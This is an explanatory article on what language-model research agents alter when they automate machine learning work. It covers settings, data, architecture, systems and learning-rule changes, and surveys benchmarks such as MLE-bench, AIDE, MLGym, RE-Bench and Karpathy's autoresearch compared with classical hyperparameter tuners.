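# What language-model research agents change when they automate machine learning work

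## Which parts of a machine learning system can an agent change?

Machine learning is the study of programs that get better at a task through experience, usually data. The introduction to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* contrasts such programs with the software of an online shop, which follows the same rules however many orders it processes, until its developers rewrite it. Learning systems still need a lot of work from people, who collect the data, write the training code, run experiments and choose what to try next. Language models can now do much of this work. A research agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it read and edit code, run experiments and act on the results. The scaffold supplies the model's tools, memory and search procedure.

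A research agent can raise a score by adjusting a number in a configuration file, cleaning up the training examples or rewriting the training procedure. The score alone does not show which of these it did.

### How training works

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The architecture is the structure that holds the weights. It determines how many layers there are, how they connect, and which parts of the text each layer can use.

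Training adjusts the weights in a repeating cycle. The code draws a batch of examples from the training data, runs the model on them and computes the objective, or loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the desired outputs. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss. Finally, an update rule uses the gradient to change the weights.

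*SmolLM3*, an account by the AI company Hugging Face of training a model with three billion weights, illustrates the remaining parts. The update rule was AdamW, a standard procedure that scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. AdamW needs settings, or hyperparameters, which are values supplied to the training procedure. Hugging Face chose a learning rate, which governs the size of each step, of 0.0002, and batches of 2.36 million tokens. The systems code spread the arithmetic over 384 graphics processors for 24 days.

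### Five kinds of change

An agent with access to the training code can alter any of these parts.

| Kind of change | What the agent alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | A value the training procedure takes as given | Lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00028 |
| Data | The examples, by selecting, filtering, reweighting or generating them | Dropping very short texts |
| Architecture | The structure of the network | Swapping one type of normalisation layer for another |
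| Systems | The speed or memory use of the same computation | Storing results that the code would otherwise recompute |
| Learning rule | The objective, the update rule, or both | Replacing AdamW with a different procedure |

Many experiments let the agent change only one part of the system. *RSI-Opt* (2026), for example, lets the agent rewrite the optimizer, the program that uses gradients to update the weights, but keeps the architecture, data order, loss, batch size and number of updates fixed. Any gain must therefore come from the update rule or its settings.

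The boundaries between the five categories are not always clear. A systems change should leave the trained model as it was, but mistakes in this layer can affect training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, which splits one layer's arithmetic across several processors. Researchers also classify changes differently, so counts from two studies may disagree. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies an edit that lengthens the text sequences and shrinks the batch as "data", while the table above would count both as settings because they are numbers the procedure takes as given. If the product is itself an agent, someone can also improve its scaffold without training anything, and that change fits none of the five categories.

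### A worked example: the preference loss

Post-training is further training of a language model after its first training on general text. One common form uses human preferences. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards responses of the preferred sort. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reduced this to a simple loss, now known as DPO. For one pair of responses it is

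L = −log σ(βΔ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

Δ measures how much more preference training has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The baseline is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Δ starts at 0. At Δ = 2, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

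β sets how tightly training holds the model to its reference, and *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) duly calls it a hyperparameter. The effect is easiest to see with raters who disagree. Suppose 73% of them prefer the first response. The average loss is then lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.73, which means βΔ is about 1. With β = 0.1 the model has to drift to Δ = 10 to get there. With β = 0.5 it can stop at Δ = 2.

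For a single pair with Δ = 2, the loss is about 0.598 at β = 0.1 and about 0.313 at β = 0.5. An agent that raises the β setting from 0.1 to 0.5 almost halves the loss without improving the model, since the weights and the pair are the same as before and only the way the loss is calculated has changed. A sensible experiment therefore scores the trained model on a separate task.

Suppose instead that the agent finds and drops pairs with doubtful labels, where the rater seems to have clicked on the wrong response. This is a data change, because the formula and β stay the same but those pairs no longer affect the weights.

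A third agent might replace the formula with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βΔ). This changes the objective, and hence the learning rule. For the same pair, the new loss is 0.8 at β = 0.1 and exactly 0 at β = 0.5. More importantly, the hinge loss is flat once Δ reaches 1/β, so the pair stops influencing the weights, whereas the original loss keeps pushing the two responses apart with a strength that shrinks but never reaches zero.

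An architecture change would alter the network whose probabilities go into Δ. For a systems change, the agent could compute the reference model's probabilities once before training and look them up afterwards, since the reference model never changes. This would speed up training without changing any of the losses.

The example also shows how the effect of a learning rule can depend on settings. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats both formulas as members of one family and compares several of them in experiments. The best β differed considerably between them, but once each had a suitable β, they performed about equally well. An agent that changes the formula without adjusting β may therefore credit the new formula with a gain that the old one would also have achieved with a better β.

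### Why the kind of change matters

The learning rule is of particular interest because later training runs inherit it. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *AI4AI-Bench* sorts agents' edits into eight finer families, argue that a better objective or update rule gets more capability out of the same computing power in every later run, including the one that produces the next agent. By contrast, hardware limits the gains from faster systems code, and a tuned setting may no longer work best when other parts of the system change, as the shifting best value of β illustrates.

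Some evidence suggests that learning rules carry over to new settings. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Chan and colleagues had GPT-4 write new losses for a small image classifier and tested each one in a training run of five epochs, or passes through the data. The three best also worked with other architectures and in runs of 100 epochs. The settings differ more in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), whose method tunes a preference objective on simulated control tasks and then applies it to language models.

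But a rewritten rule can overfit too. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 to search for new preference losses, holding the other settings fixed. On the benchmark that guided the search, the highest-scoring new loss reached 7.978 out of 10, against 7.888 for DPO. A second benchmark compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The model trained with the new loss won 72% of the time, and the one trained with DPO won 79%. Other losses from the same search did transfer well, so transfer needs to be tested case by case.

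The answer also bears on whether AI-built successors would be trained networks or hand-written programs.

### The agent's loop

Most research agents repeat a cycle in which they propose a change, edit the code, run it, score the result, and keep or discard the edit. In the version He et al. describe, the language model receives the current training code and a summary of what has happened so far, and returns a description of a change together with a patch. A separate program runs the patched code and measures a score. If the score improves by more than a noise threshold, the patch stays and the next proposal builds on it. Otherwise, the code reverts. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), people set up and launch this cycle but don't choose any of the trials.

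The programmer Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is a compact and much-copied example. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes its task, in which the agent edits one file, train.py, which trains a small language model for 300 seconds and prints its loss on held-out text. A run that crashes, times out or runs out of memory counts as a failed experiment. At five minutes a run, one processor can complete at most 288 runs a day.

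The score inside the loop is often not the final score but a proxy metric, which takes little compute and which the agent can check as often as it likes. In AI4AI-Bench, the agent has four hours to work with a proxy. Its code then trains a model from a clean start for up to twelve hours, and an evaluator the agent could never access scores the result. The two scores can differ substantially. When He and colleagues ran an autoresearch-style loop for 300 iterations, the loss it was optimising fell by 0.142, but the loss on other text fell by only 0.058.

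Several kinds of system use some form of this cycle, and *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known examples of most of them. Engineering agents such as AIDE search a tree of program versions for the one that scores best on a given metric, often in data-science competitions. Script editors such as autoresearch rewrite an existing training file. Paper writers such as The AI Scientist start with an idea, run experiments and draft a manuscript. Evolutionary code-search systems such as AlphaEvolve repeatedly score programs that a model has rewritten and build on the best.

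### Counting what agents do

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes a machine learning system. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints the DPO loss as a short Python function, with β = 0.1 among the arguments at the top and the objective on one line further down. Changing the value of β and replacing the learning rule would each take a one-line edit. Chi and colleagues also note that a thousand-line refactoring can leave the training procedure unchanged.

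The size of the gain is no better a guide. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had research agents improve a nine-billion-weight language model that uses tools and writes code. In one run, the research agent meant to continue from an already trained model, but a wrong file path made the code start from random weights. Correcting the path raised the score from 0 to 12 out of 50 tasks.

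Reading and classifying each edit lets researchers measure three separate things: how often agents try a kind of change, how often they keep it, and how much of the improvement it explains.

How often an agent tries a change reflects the agent's habits more than the change's value. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that agents doing post-training used annealing, a closing phase of training at a falling learning rate, 119 times, and that 5 of those uses coincided with an improvement. The agents used training data related to the target benchmark 26 times, and 8 of those uses coincided with an improvement. Counts of attempts also need careful interpretation, because one attempt may contain several changes. In VibeTraining-Bench, for example, all seven designs that one agent produced for a tool-use task changed both the data and the training procedure.

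How often a kind of change is kept depends on how often agents propose it and how often those proposals pass the threshold. Suppose an agent proposes 60 settings changes and 10 new losses, and that half of the former and a tenth of the latter pass. The agent then keeps 30 settings changes and one new loss, so the ratio rises from 6 to 1 among proposals to 30 to 1 among kept edits. He and colleagues expect this pattern because small adjustments reliably improve the score a little, while structural edits often make it worse. Kept edits also go into the history that the model reads before its next proposal, which makes similar proposals more likely. In He and colleagues' small language-model pretraining task, 74% of accepted edits by iteration 200 modified the learning-rate schedule or the settings of AdamW. Many were as slight as lengthening the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning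 rate climbs, from 200 steps to 220, but each counts as one kept edit, just as a new architecture would.

The share of the gain is the most informative of the three and the hardest to measure. One agent in VibeTraining-Bench, working on software repair, first trained its model on demonstrations for 1,536 problems, and the model solved 45 of 150 validation tasks. The agent then fixed the model's scaffold, which had been using the wrong Python installation, and the model solved 55. The weights had not changed, so this gain can be credited to the scaffold. Training on 4,096 problems instead gave 54, and a second pass through the larger set gave 68. Although the extra data made little difference after one pass, it may have contributed to the gain from the second, since a second pass through the smaller set might have helped much less. Only running that second pass on the smaller set could show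 whether it did.

Restricting what an agent may change gives a cleaner comparison. Peng and colleagues did this on a set of command-line tasks where the starting system scored 8.9%. An agent that could edit only the scaffold ended with the same score. With access only to data and training, it reached 13.5%, and with access to everything, 22.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the difference. Taken at face value, scaffold edits added nothing on their own but nearly nine percentage points when combined with changes to data and training.

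## What do agents change in competition and engineering tasks?

Much of the evidence on research agents comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Organisers publish a dataset and a metric, and teams compete to predict the withheld labels of test examples. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench*, a benchmark for agents, from 75 of these competitions. They started with 5,673 completed competitions and screened 586 of them by hand. The final 75 cover text, images, sound, tables and other data. For 22 of them, they estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Many later studies use only these 22, called MLE-bench Lite, because running the full set is expensive.

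In the standard setup, an agent gets the competition's description and data, a machine with one graphics processor, and 24 hours. It submits a CSV file, a plain-text table with a prediction for each test example. A tool checks whether the file is valid but gives no score. The predictions must come from a separate model, not from the agent's own knowledge, and the agent may not look up solutions online.

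The grader compares the submission's score with the competition's human leaderboard and applies Kaggle's medal rules. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires finishing in the top 10%, silver in the top 5% and gold in roughly the top 1%. With fewer than 100 teams, the top 40% is enough for bronze. The main result is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

### Why the learning algorithm stays a library call

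LightGBM is a common choice for data in tables. This free software library builds a predictor from many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The library supplies the learning rule, and an agent can start the training with a line or two of code. The agent works on the rest of the script, where it computes more informative columns from the raw data (feature engineering), picks a model and its settings, and may combine the predictions of several models (ensembling).

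The scoring encourages this division of labour. The grader scores only the predictions, so a new learning rule doesn't help unless it beats the library's within 24 hours. Chan and colleagues found that agents could score well on competitions that can be solved with well-known approaches. The top score is also very close to the median on three of the Lite competitions, according to the project's code repository, *MLE-Bench*, so the small gain from averaging a few models could move a submission up many places. Zou and colleagues object that the benchmark's emphasis on data pipelines, managing experiments and formatting submissions may shift attention away from core machine learning.

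At first, agents' medal rates did not depend much on computing power. When Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold, it won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no graphics processor, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. Chance could explain these differences. In the logs they read from the machine with two, the agent never tried to use the second processor.

### Scores up to November 2026

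The best agent in the original tests, OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of competitions. Two years later, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% with the standard 24 hours, matching the best earlier result, and 76.0% with 48 hours. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported 70.2% in 24 hours. Chen and colleagues ran each time budget only once, and their two results differ by four medals, so some of the gain from the extra day may be luck.

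The leaderboard in the project's repository includes a higher 24-hour figure, 77.8%, from February 2026, but that entry is marked as using leaked test labels. In one competition, for example, a column in the data reveals the answer. The best unmarked entry, also from February, reached 61.3%.

Medals are a coarse measure of what an agent has improved. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a competition to spot cactuses in aerial photographs, where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so a submission that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. The ranking of agents also depends on which medals are counted. At 48 hours, the Pro² agent won gold in 25.3% of competitions, while MARS+, an earlier system with a lower overall medal rate, won gold in 33.8%. Pro²'s advantage came from turning weak results into bronze and silver medals.

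### What a strong agent altered

Chen and colleagues describe two competitions in enough detail to show which edits produced the gains. In one, the task is to write a program that reads drawings of molecules and outputs each molecule's standard text identifier. The metric is the average number of character edits needed to correct the output. The agent hypothesized that the usual shrinking of images to 224 by 224 pixels blurred the chemical bonds. It cropped the white margins and used 384 by 384 pixels, and the validation error fell from above 15 to 4.61. It then changed how the trained model's output is converted to text, using a search that accounts for how many bonds each atom can form, and the validation error fell to 1.73. The error on the hidden test set was 1.89, enough for a bronze medal.

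Neither of these edits involves a new learning rule. The first changes the inputs, so it is closest to a data change. The second does not change training, so it falls outside the five categories of change.

The other competition involves detecting breast cancer in X-ray images. Fewer than 2% of the cases are malignant, and the specks that indicate cancer fill less than a thousandth of the image. The agent raised the resolution to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, chose a small modern image network and switched to the focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well. The validation score rose from 0.258 to 0.351. The focal loss is a different objective, so the learning rule did change here, although the agent selected a published formula rather than writing its own. Because the agent made all three changes together, it is impossible to tell how much the loss contributed.

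The agent next tried a larger network and twice as many passes through the data, and the score collapsed to 0.044. Its attempts to stabilise the training ran past the four-hour limit per experiment, so the small network was the best it could train in the time allowed. This suggests that computing power, which had not held back GPT-4o in 2024, had become a constraint for agents that train image models at high resolution.

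Scaffolds determine some of what agents change. The Pro² scaffold ends each run with a tuning phase, in which a reviewing model rejects any edit to the architecture, the algorithm or the data. Only values such as the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the ensemble weights may vary. Nearly all the edits in this phase would therefore be to settings and ensembling, regardless of what the language model might have changed without the restriction.

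### AIDE: a search over whole scripts

Traditional automated machine learning searches a list of models and settings that an expert wrote in advance. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a language model rewrite the entire program. It stores its attempts in a tree. Each node is a complete Python script with its validation score, and each branch connects a script to a revised version.

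The language model in AIDE has three jobs. To draft, it outlines a plan, such as a network architecture or an idea for new features, and writes a script from scratch. To debug, it reads the error log of a failed script and repairs it. To improve, it makes a single change to a working script, such as swapping the optimizer, so that any difference in the score comes from that change. AIDE chooses the next job by a fixed rule: it first writes a set number of drafts, then repairs broken scripts up to a limit, and otherwise improves the script with the best score. The model sees a summary of earlier attempts, not the full logs.

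On 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data, AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51% of human participants on average. H2O, a conventional automated system, beat 35%, but it had only ten minutes to search. The scaffold made an even larger difference on MLE-bench, where AIDE with GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% for two general-purpose scaffolds using the same model. Chan and colleagues noticed that the general-purpose scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out.

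### AIRA-dojo: search policy against operators

AIDE's results could come from how it picks scripts or how it edits them. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) introduces AIRA-dojo, a framework for separating the two. The search policy chooses which script to work on, and the operators (draft, debug, improve and a few others) produce the new version.

They first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its policy, which always builds on the best script so far. One alternative was Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to less promising branches in case they lead to better scripts. Another was evolutionary search, which maintains a population of scripts. Neither did noticeably better than AIDE's policy, and removing AIDE's summary of past attempts made almost no difference.

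New operators did help. Toledo and colleagues told the model to start with simple solutions and try more elaborate ones later. When drafting or improving, the model saw only other attempts that started from the same script, which was meant to stop it repeating itself. When debugging, it saw the full chain of earlier fixes. The prompts also encouraged longer reasoning. The table gives the results on MLE-bench Lite.

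| What changed | Language model | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, with AIDE's simple search policy | DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Search policy, with the new operators | DeepSeek R1 | 45.5% | 47% |
| The surrounding environment, with AIDE unchanged | o1-preview | 35.2% | 45.9% |

The operators limited performance more than the search policy did, at least for these models. But the largest gain came from moving AIDE into AIRA-dojo. That move brought a more powerful graphics processor and different software, so the gain has no single explanation. In all three comparisons, the researchers changed the agent, which then wrote better scripts, but they did not change how the submitted models learn.

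Toledo and colleagues also measured how much agents lose by choosing scripts on validation scores. Their agents judge each script by cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and averages the results over all five choices. Over a 24-hour run, AIDE's medal rate estimated this way kept rising, while its medal rate on the real test set levelled off and even fell slightly. The agents' medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had picked their final scripts by test score, so the agents often found a better script than the one they submitted. Some of the late edits that an agent keeps therefore improve only its validation score, and a log of kept edits overstates what they achieved. Submitting the three scripts with the best validation scores and counting the best of them recovered about 10 percentage points.

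### Which models agents plan to use

Agents decide early in a competition which models to train, and this is one of their most important decisions. Audran-Reiss, Armengol Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, asked whether agents do better when they consider a wider range of models. They collected 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, using six language models in AIDE and AIRA scaffolds.

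Every run begins with up to five drafts. From each draft, the researchers extracted the general approach the agent planned to take, such as decision trees or a transformer, and the specific model, grouping variants of the same family together. They measured the variety of architectures with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of drafts that use architecture i. An agent that always plans the same architecture scores 0. If it splits its drafts evenly between two, it scores 1, and four equally common architectures give 2.

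The scaffold clearly affected how varied the agents' plans were. With OpenAI's o3 as the language model, 70% of the AIDE scaffold's drafts used either boosted decision trees or convolutional networks, a standard design for images. LightGBM and an image network called EfficientNet alone made up 43% of the planned models. With the AIRA scaffold and the same language model, it took nine models to make up that share. Across all the runs, agents with more varied plans also won more medals. The stronger language models averaged 3.5 different architectures in their first five drafts, and the weaker ones 2.8. The correlation between variety and medals could simply mean that better language models both come up with more varied ideas and write better code.

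Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore tested one language model, DeepSeek R1, on the 22 Lite competitions with two sets of prompts. The normal prompts included the model's earlier drafts and asked for varied ideas and increasing complexity. The altered prompts asked for ideas similar to the earlier drafts and did not request increasing complexity. With the altered prompts, the share of competitions in which the five drafts contained at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 points with the simple search policy and by 8.4 points with Monte Carlo tree search.

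This is good evidence that the prompts matter, but weaker evidence that variety itself does. Removing the request for more complex drafts may have made the ideas worse as well as more alike. Zou and colleagues compared six agents on their own benchmark, FML-bench, and found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. Agents that converged early and explored in a focused direction did better. The two results may be compatible, because FML-bench tasks start from an existing codebase, whereas an agent on MLE-bench starts with no code and can spend a whole day on an unsuitable model. Trying several model families first takes little time and reduces that risk.

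Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that the agent's initial approach is important. On the Lite competitions, a plain coding loop won medals with 12.1% of its first complete solutions. Letting the agent search for relevant methods beforehand raised this to 28.8%. The Pro² agent, which also diagnoses what makes the task difficult and looks for methods that address it, reached 57.6%. After a full day of experiments, its medal rate was 89.4%, so it had won nearly two-thirds of its medals before it began to revise its work in response to scores.

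On the five hardest tasks, Chen and colleagues counted how many techniques from winning human entries appeared in the agent's code. Solutions with more of these techniques tended to score higher. At least on those tasks, agents seem to improve more by knowing the relevant methods and combining them successfully than by inventing new ones.

### MLGym: improving code that already works

A benchmark can accept a new algorithm as the answer, rather than the prediction file that Kaggle tasks require. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) contains 13 tasks from areas such as image recognition, language modelling, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and game theory. The agent receives baseline code and tries to improve on it. Depending on the task, it may submit trained weights, a reinforcement learning algorithm or code for a game strategy.

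The agents usually beat the baselines by finding better hyperparameters. Nathani and colleagues saw no new algorithms or architectures and no substantial improvements. The submission format cannot fully explain the lack of new algorithms, since some of the tasks asked for them. Tuning may still have been the sensible choice for an agent that had to make some improvement to working code, because changing a learning rate seldom breaks a program.

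MLGym tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. All five models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. On MLE-bench, the best agents of late 2026 score more than 50 percentage points higher than o1-preview in AIDE. MLGym's finding is therefore useful as a record of what agents did at the time, but not as evidence of current agents' abilities.

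### RE-Bench: faster code and longer time limits

In 2024 the evaluation nonprofit METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks, and had human experts attempt them in timed sessions. According to Nathani and colleagues' summary of the results, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours. The agents of 2024 thus made quick early progress but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

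In one of the tasks, the agent has to make a systems change by speeding up a kernel, a small program that does a particular calculation on a graphics processor. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE's kernel, written in the Triton language, was better than the human experts' even when the experts had extra time. They connect this with the task's reliable feedback. An agent can time a kernel directly and check its output, whereas a cross-validation score only estimates how a model will do on new data. AIDE always builds on the best version so far, which is safer when the ranking of versions is reliable.

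Later models have come close to completing the whole suite. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles results from METR's published run logs, with each attempt marked as a success or failure. The success rate was 1% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures use a different scale from the comparison with human experts, so they do not show how far the newest models would now lead at 32 hours. They also do not show what the successful agents changed.

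### Do the findings reflect the tasks or the agents?

On MLE-bench, the task largely explains what agents change. An experienced human competitor would also use LightGBM or a pretrained image network and spend the day on features and ensembles, so an agent that does the same has understood the competition. Agents rarely need to write a learning rule to win medals, so their medals provide almost no information about whether they could write a useful one. The kernel task has the opposite bias, because an agent can succeed only by making a systems change.

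The scaffold explains another part of what agents change. o3 planned noticeably different models in AIDE than in AIRA, and a scaffold that prompts for one small change at a time will produce small changes. Researchers who want to learn what a language model tends to do should therefore test it in more than one scaffold.

In MLGym, agents mostly tuned settings even though several tasks invited new algorithms, so the tasks explain the agents' behavior less well there than elsewhere. But the models were weak by current standards, and they may have avoided ambitious edits because they programmed poorly. Running a current model on the same 13 tasks and classifying its edits by kind would help to show whether the agents favored tuning because the models were limited or because tuning easily beat the baselines.

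## Is free editing of a training script more than hyperparameter search?

Karpathy's autoresearch, with its five-minute training runs, gives an agent more freedom than most benchmarks do. The agent may rewrite anything in train.py, whose roughly 630 lines contain the network, the optimizer and the training loop. A second file, prepare.py, handles the data and stays fixed. The third, program.md, holds plain-language instructions that a person writes for the agent. The score that decides whether an edit stays is the validation loss in bits per byte:

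bpb = total loss on held-out text / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Bits per byte is the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode one byte of the text, so lower is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps scores comparable if the agent changes how the text is split into tokens.

### The edits that autoresearch kept

Karpathy published a chart of 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. The investor Garry Tan reproduces its labels in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. These are the first eleven edits after the baseline, sorted by kind of change.

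| Kept edit | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Halve the batch, from 524,000 to 262,000 tokens | Settings |
| Start lowering the learning rate earlier, for the last 70% of the run instead of 50% | Settings |
| Warm up the learning rate over the first 5% of the run | Settings |
| Use nine layers instead of eight, at the same width | Architecture |
| Halve the initial value of a learned scale factor | Settings |
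| Double the learning rate of the output layer | Settings |
| Give a larger share of layers a short attention window | Architecture |
| Cut the short window from a half to a quarter of the text | Architecture |
| Cut it again, to an eighth | Architecture |
| Raise the learning rate of the input embeddings from 0.6 to 0.8 | Settings |
| Raise a constant in the encoding of word positions from 10,000 to 50,000 | Architecture |

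Six of the eleven changes are to settings and five are to the architecture. None alters the learning rule or the systems code, and the fixed prepare.py left little room for data changes. Even the architecture changes replace one value with another, so a conventional tuner could have tried all eleven if someone had listed those values in advance.

The five-minute time limit favours some of these edits. Halving the batch size gives the model about twice as many weight updates in that time, and a shorter attention window makes each update faster. The largest single gain in a 10.5-hour session described in adlrocha's *Auto-research* came from halving the batch size. The same change might not help under a different time limit or on different hardware.

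Karpathy also ran a private version of autoresearch on nanochat, a larger codebase for training language models. Nanochat's main score is the time eight H100 processors need to train a model that outperforms OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 edits over two days on a 12-layer model, and about 20 of them lowered the validation loss. These edits also worked on a 24-layer model, and the training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

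Schmid reports in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the agent found that several settings had poor values, namely AdamW's averaging constants, the weight-decay schedule and the initial weights. It also made two architecture changes, adjusting the attention window and adding a missing multiplier that lets attention focus on fewer tokens. Finally, it regularised a group of weights called value embeddings, which had no regularisation before. This is a settings change if seen as raising a penalty from zero, and otherwise a small change to the learning rule. gu-log reports that Karpathy said the improvements were real but were not novel research.

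The nanochat record just before this one came mainly from people changing the training dataset. nanochat's *Leaderboard* credits a contributor with discovering that a different dataset, ClimbMix, worked better. The record time fell by roughly 27% from about 2.76 hours, compared with 11% for the agent's 20 edits together. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times without success, so this was not an easy gain that the agent had overlooked.

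### Does the agent tune because nobody asks for more?

In the Hacker News discussion *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), one programmer argued that most autoresearch projects were reinventing hyperparameter tuning. Karpathy disagreed because the agent learns from earlier runs and can change the code in any way. But he conceded that, without more specific instructions, the agent seemed to default to something resembling hyperparameter tuning.

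A second round on nanochat supports that explanation. Karpathy changed program.md to suggest looking for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project where people compete to train a small model faster. He wrote on Hacker News that the agent did a lot more tuning but also added new architecture code. Two of the additions that helped were a smear gate, which lets each token draw on the one before it, and a backout connection, which removes part of an earlier layer's output before the final prediction. Training time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. One sentence of instructions changed the kind of edit the agent made, although the ideas came from people.

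The search procedure also affects what an agent finds. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version of autoresearch on a consumer graphics card. A single agent improved the model at first, then stalled once it had tried the obvious hyperparameter tweaks. An agent that tests one edit at a time can also miss combinations of edits. The software company SkyPilot gave Claude Code 16 processors, and the agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours, often 10 to 13 at once. After testing six model widths in parallel, it found that width mattered more than any single hyperparameter.

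A network's width is part of its architecture, but it is also a number that any hyperparameter tuner can vary. Measuring what an agent gains from editing code therefore requires comparing it with a tuner that can also vary such numbers.

### Conventional tuners on the same script

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares free editing of a training script with hyperparameter search. A small program scanned train.py for constants with names in capital letters and found 14. Four set the network's depth, its width relative to depth, the size of its attention heads, and the pattern of short and long attention windows. The other ten are two batch sizes, four learning rates, the weight decay, and three values that shape the learning-rate schedule. The researchers chose the range for each constant by hand. Their hyperparameter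 search therefore includes some architecture changes.

The researchers tested nine methods on a model of about 50 million weights. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one processor, split into five-minute runs. This did not include the time the language models took to write proposals. The researchers repeated everything with three random seeds. All methods started from Karpathy's script, which scores about 0.991.

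The four conventional methods include random search, SMAC and TPE. Random search picks values without using earlier results. SMAC uses a collection of decision trees to predict the scores of untried values. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, splits past trials into a better group and the rest. It estimates how often a value x occurs in the better group, l(x), and in the rest, g(x), then tries values for which l(x)/g(x) is high. If learning rates around 0.03 are four times as common among the better trials as among the rest, TPE will try more learning rates in that range.

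CMA-ES, which stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws its trials from a bell-shaped cloud of possible values,

x ~ N(μ, σ²C)

where μ is the centre of the cloud, σ its size and C its shape. After scoring some trials, the algorithm moves the centre towards the better ones and stretches the cloud in the directions that led to them. It can learn, for example, that deeper networks need lower learning rates.

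Four other methods rely on a language model. Two are versions of LLAMBO, in which the model predicts how well candidate values will score. In the third, the model chooses values for the 14 constants directly, and in the fourth it rewrites train.py, as in autoresearch. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. The table shows each method's best score, averaged over the three seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds.

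| Method | Language model | Best bits per byte | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | None | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
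| LLAMBO, original design | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Choosing the 14 values | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the conventional methods but does not close it, even with the best language models. Their numbers do not support this for Opus. It trails TPE by 0.0002, but the standard error of that difference, with three seeds each, is about 0.0019, so the two are tied. Opus also has a slightly better average than CMA-ES. Conventional tuning has a clearer advantage over the smaller Qwen model, because the tuners found a configuration of similar quality about four times faster.

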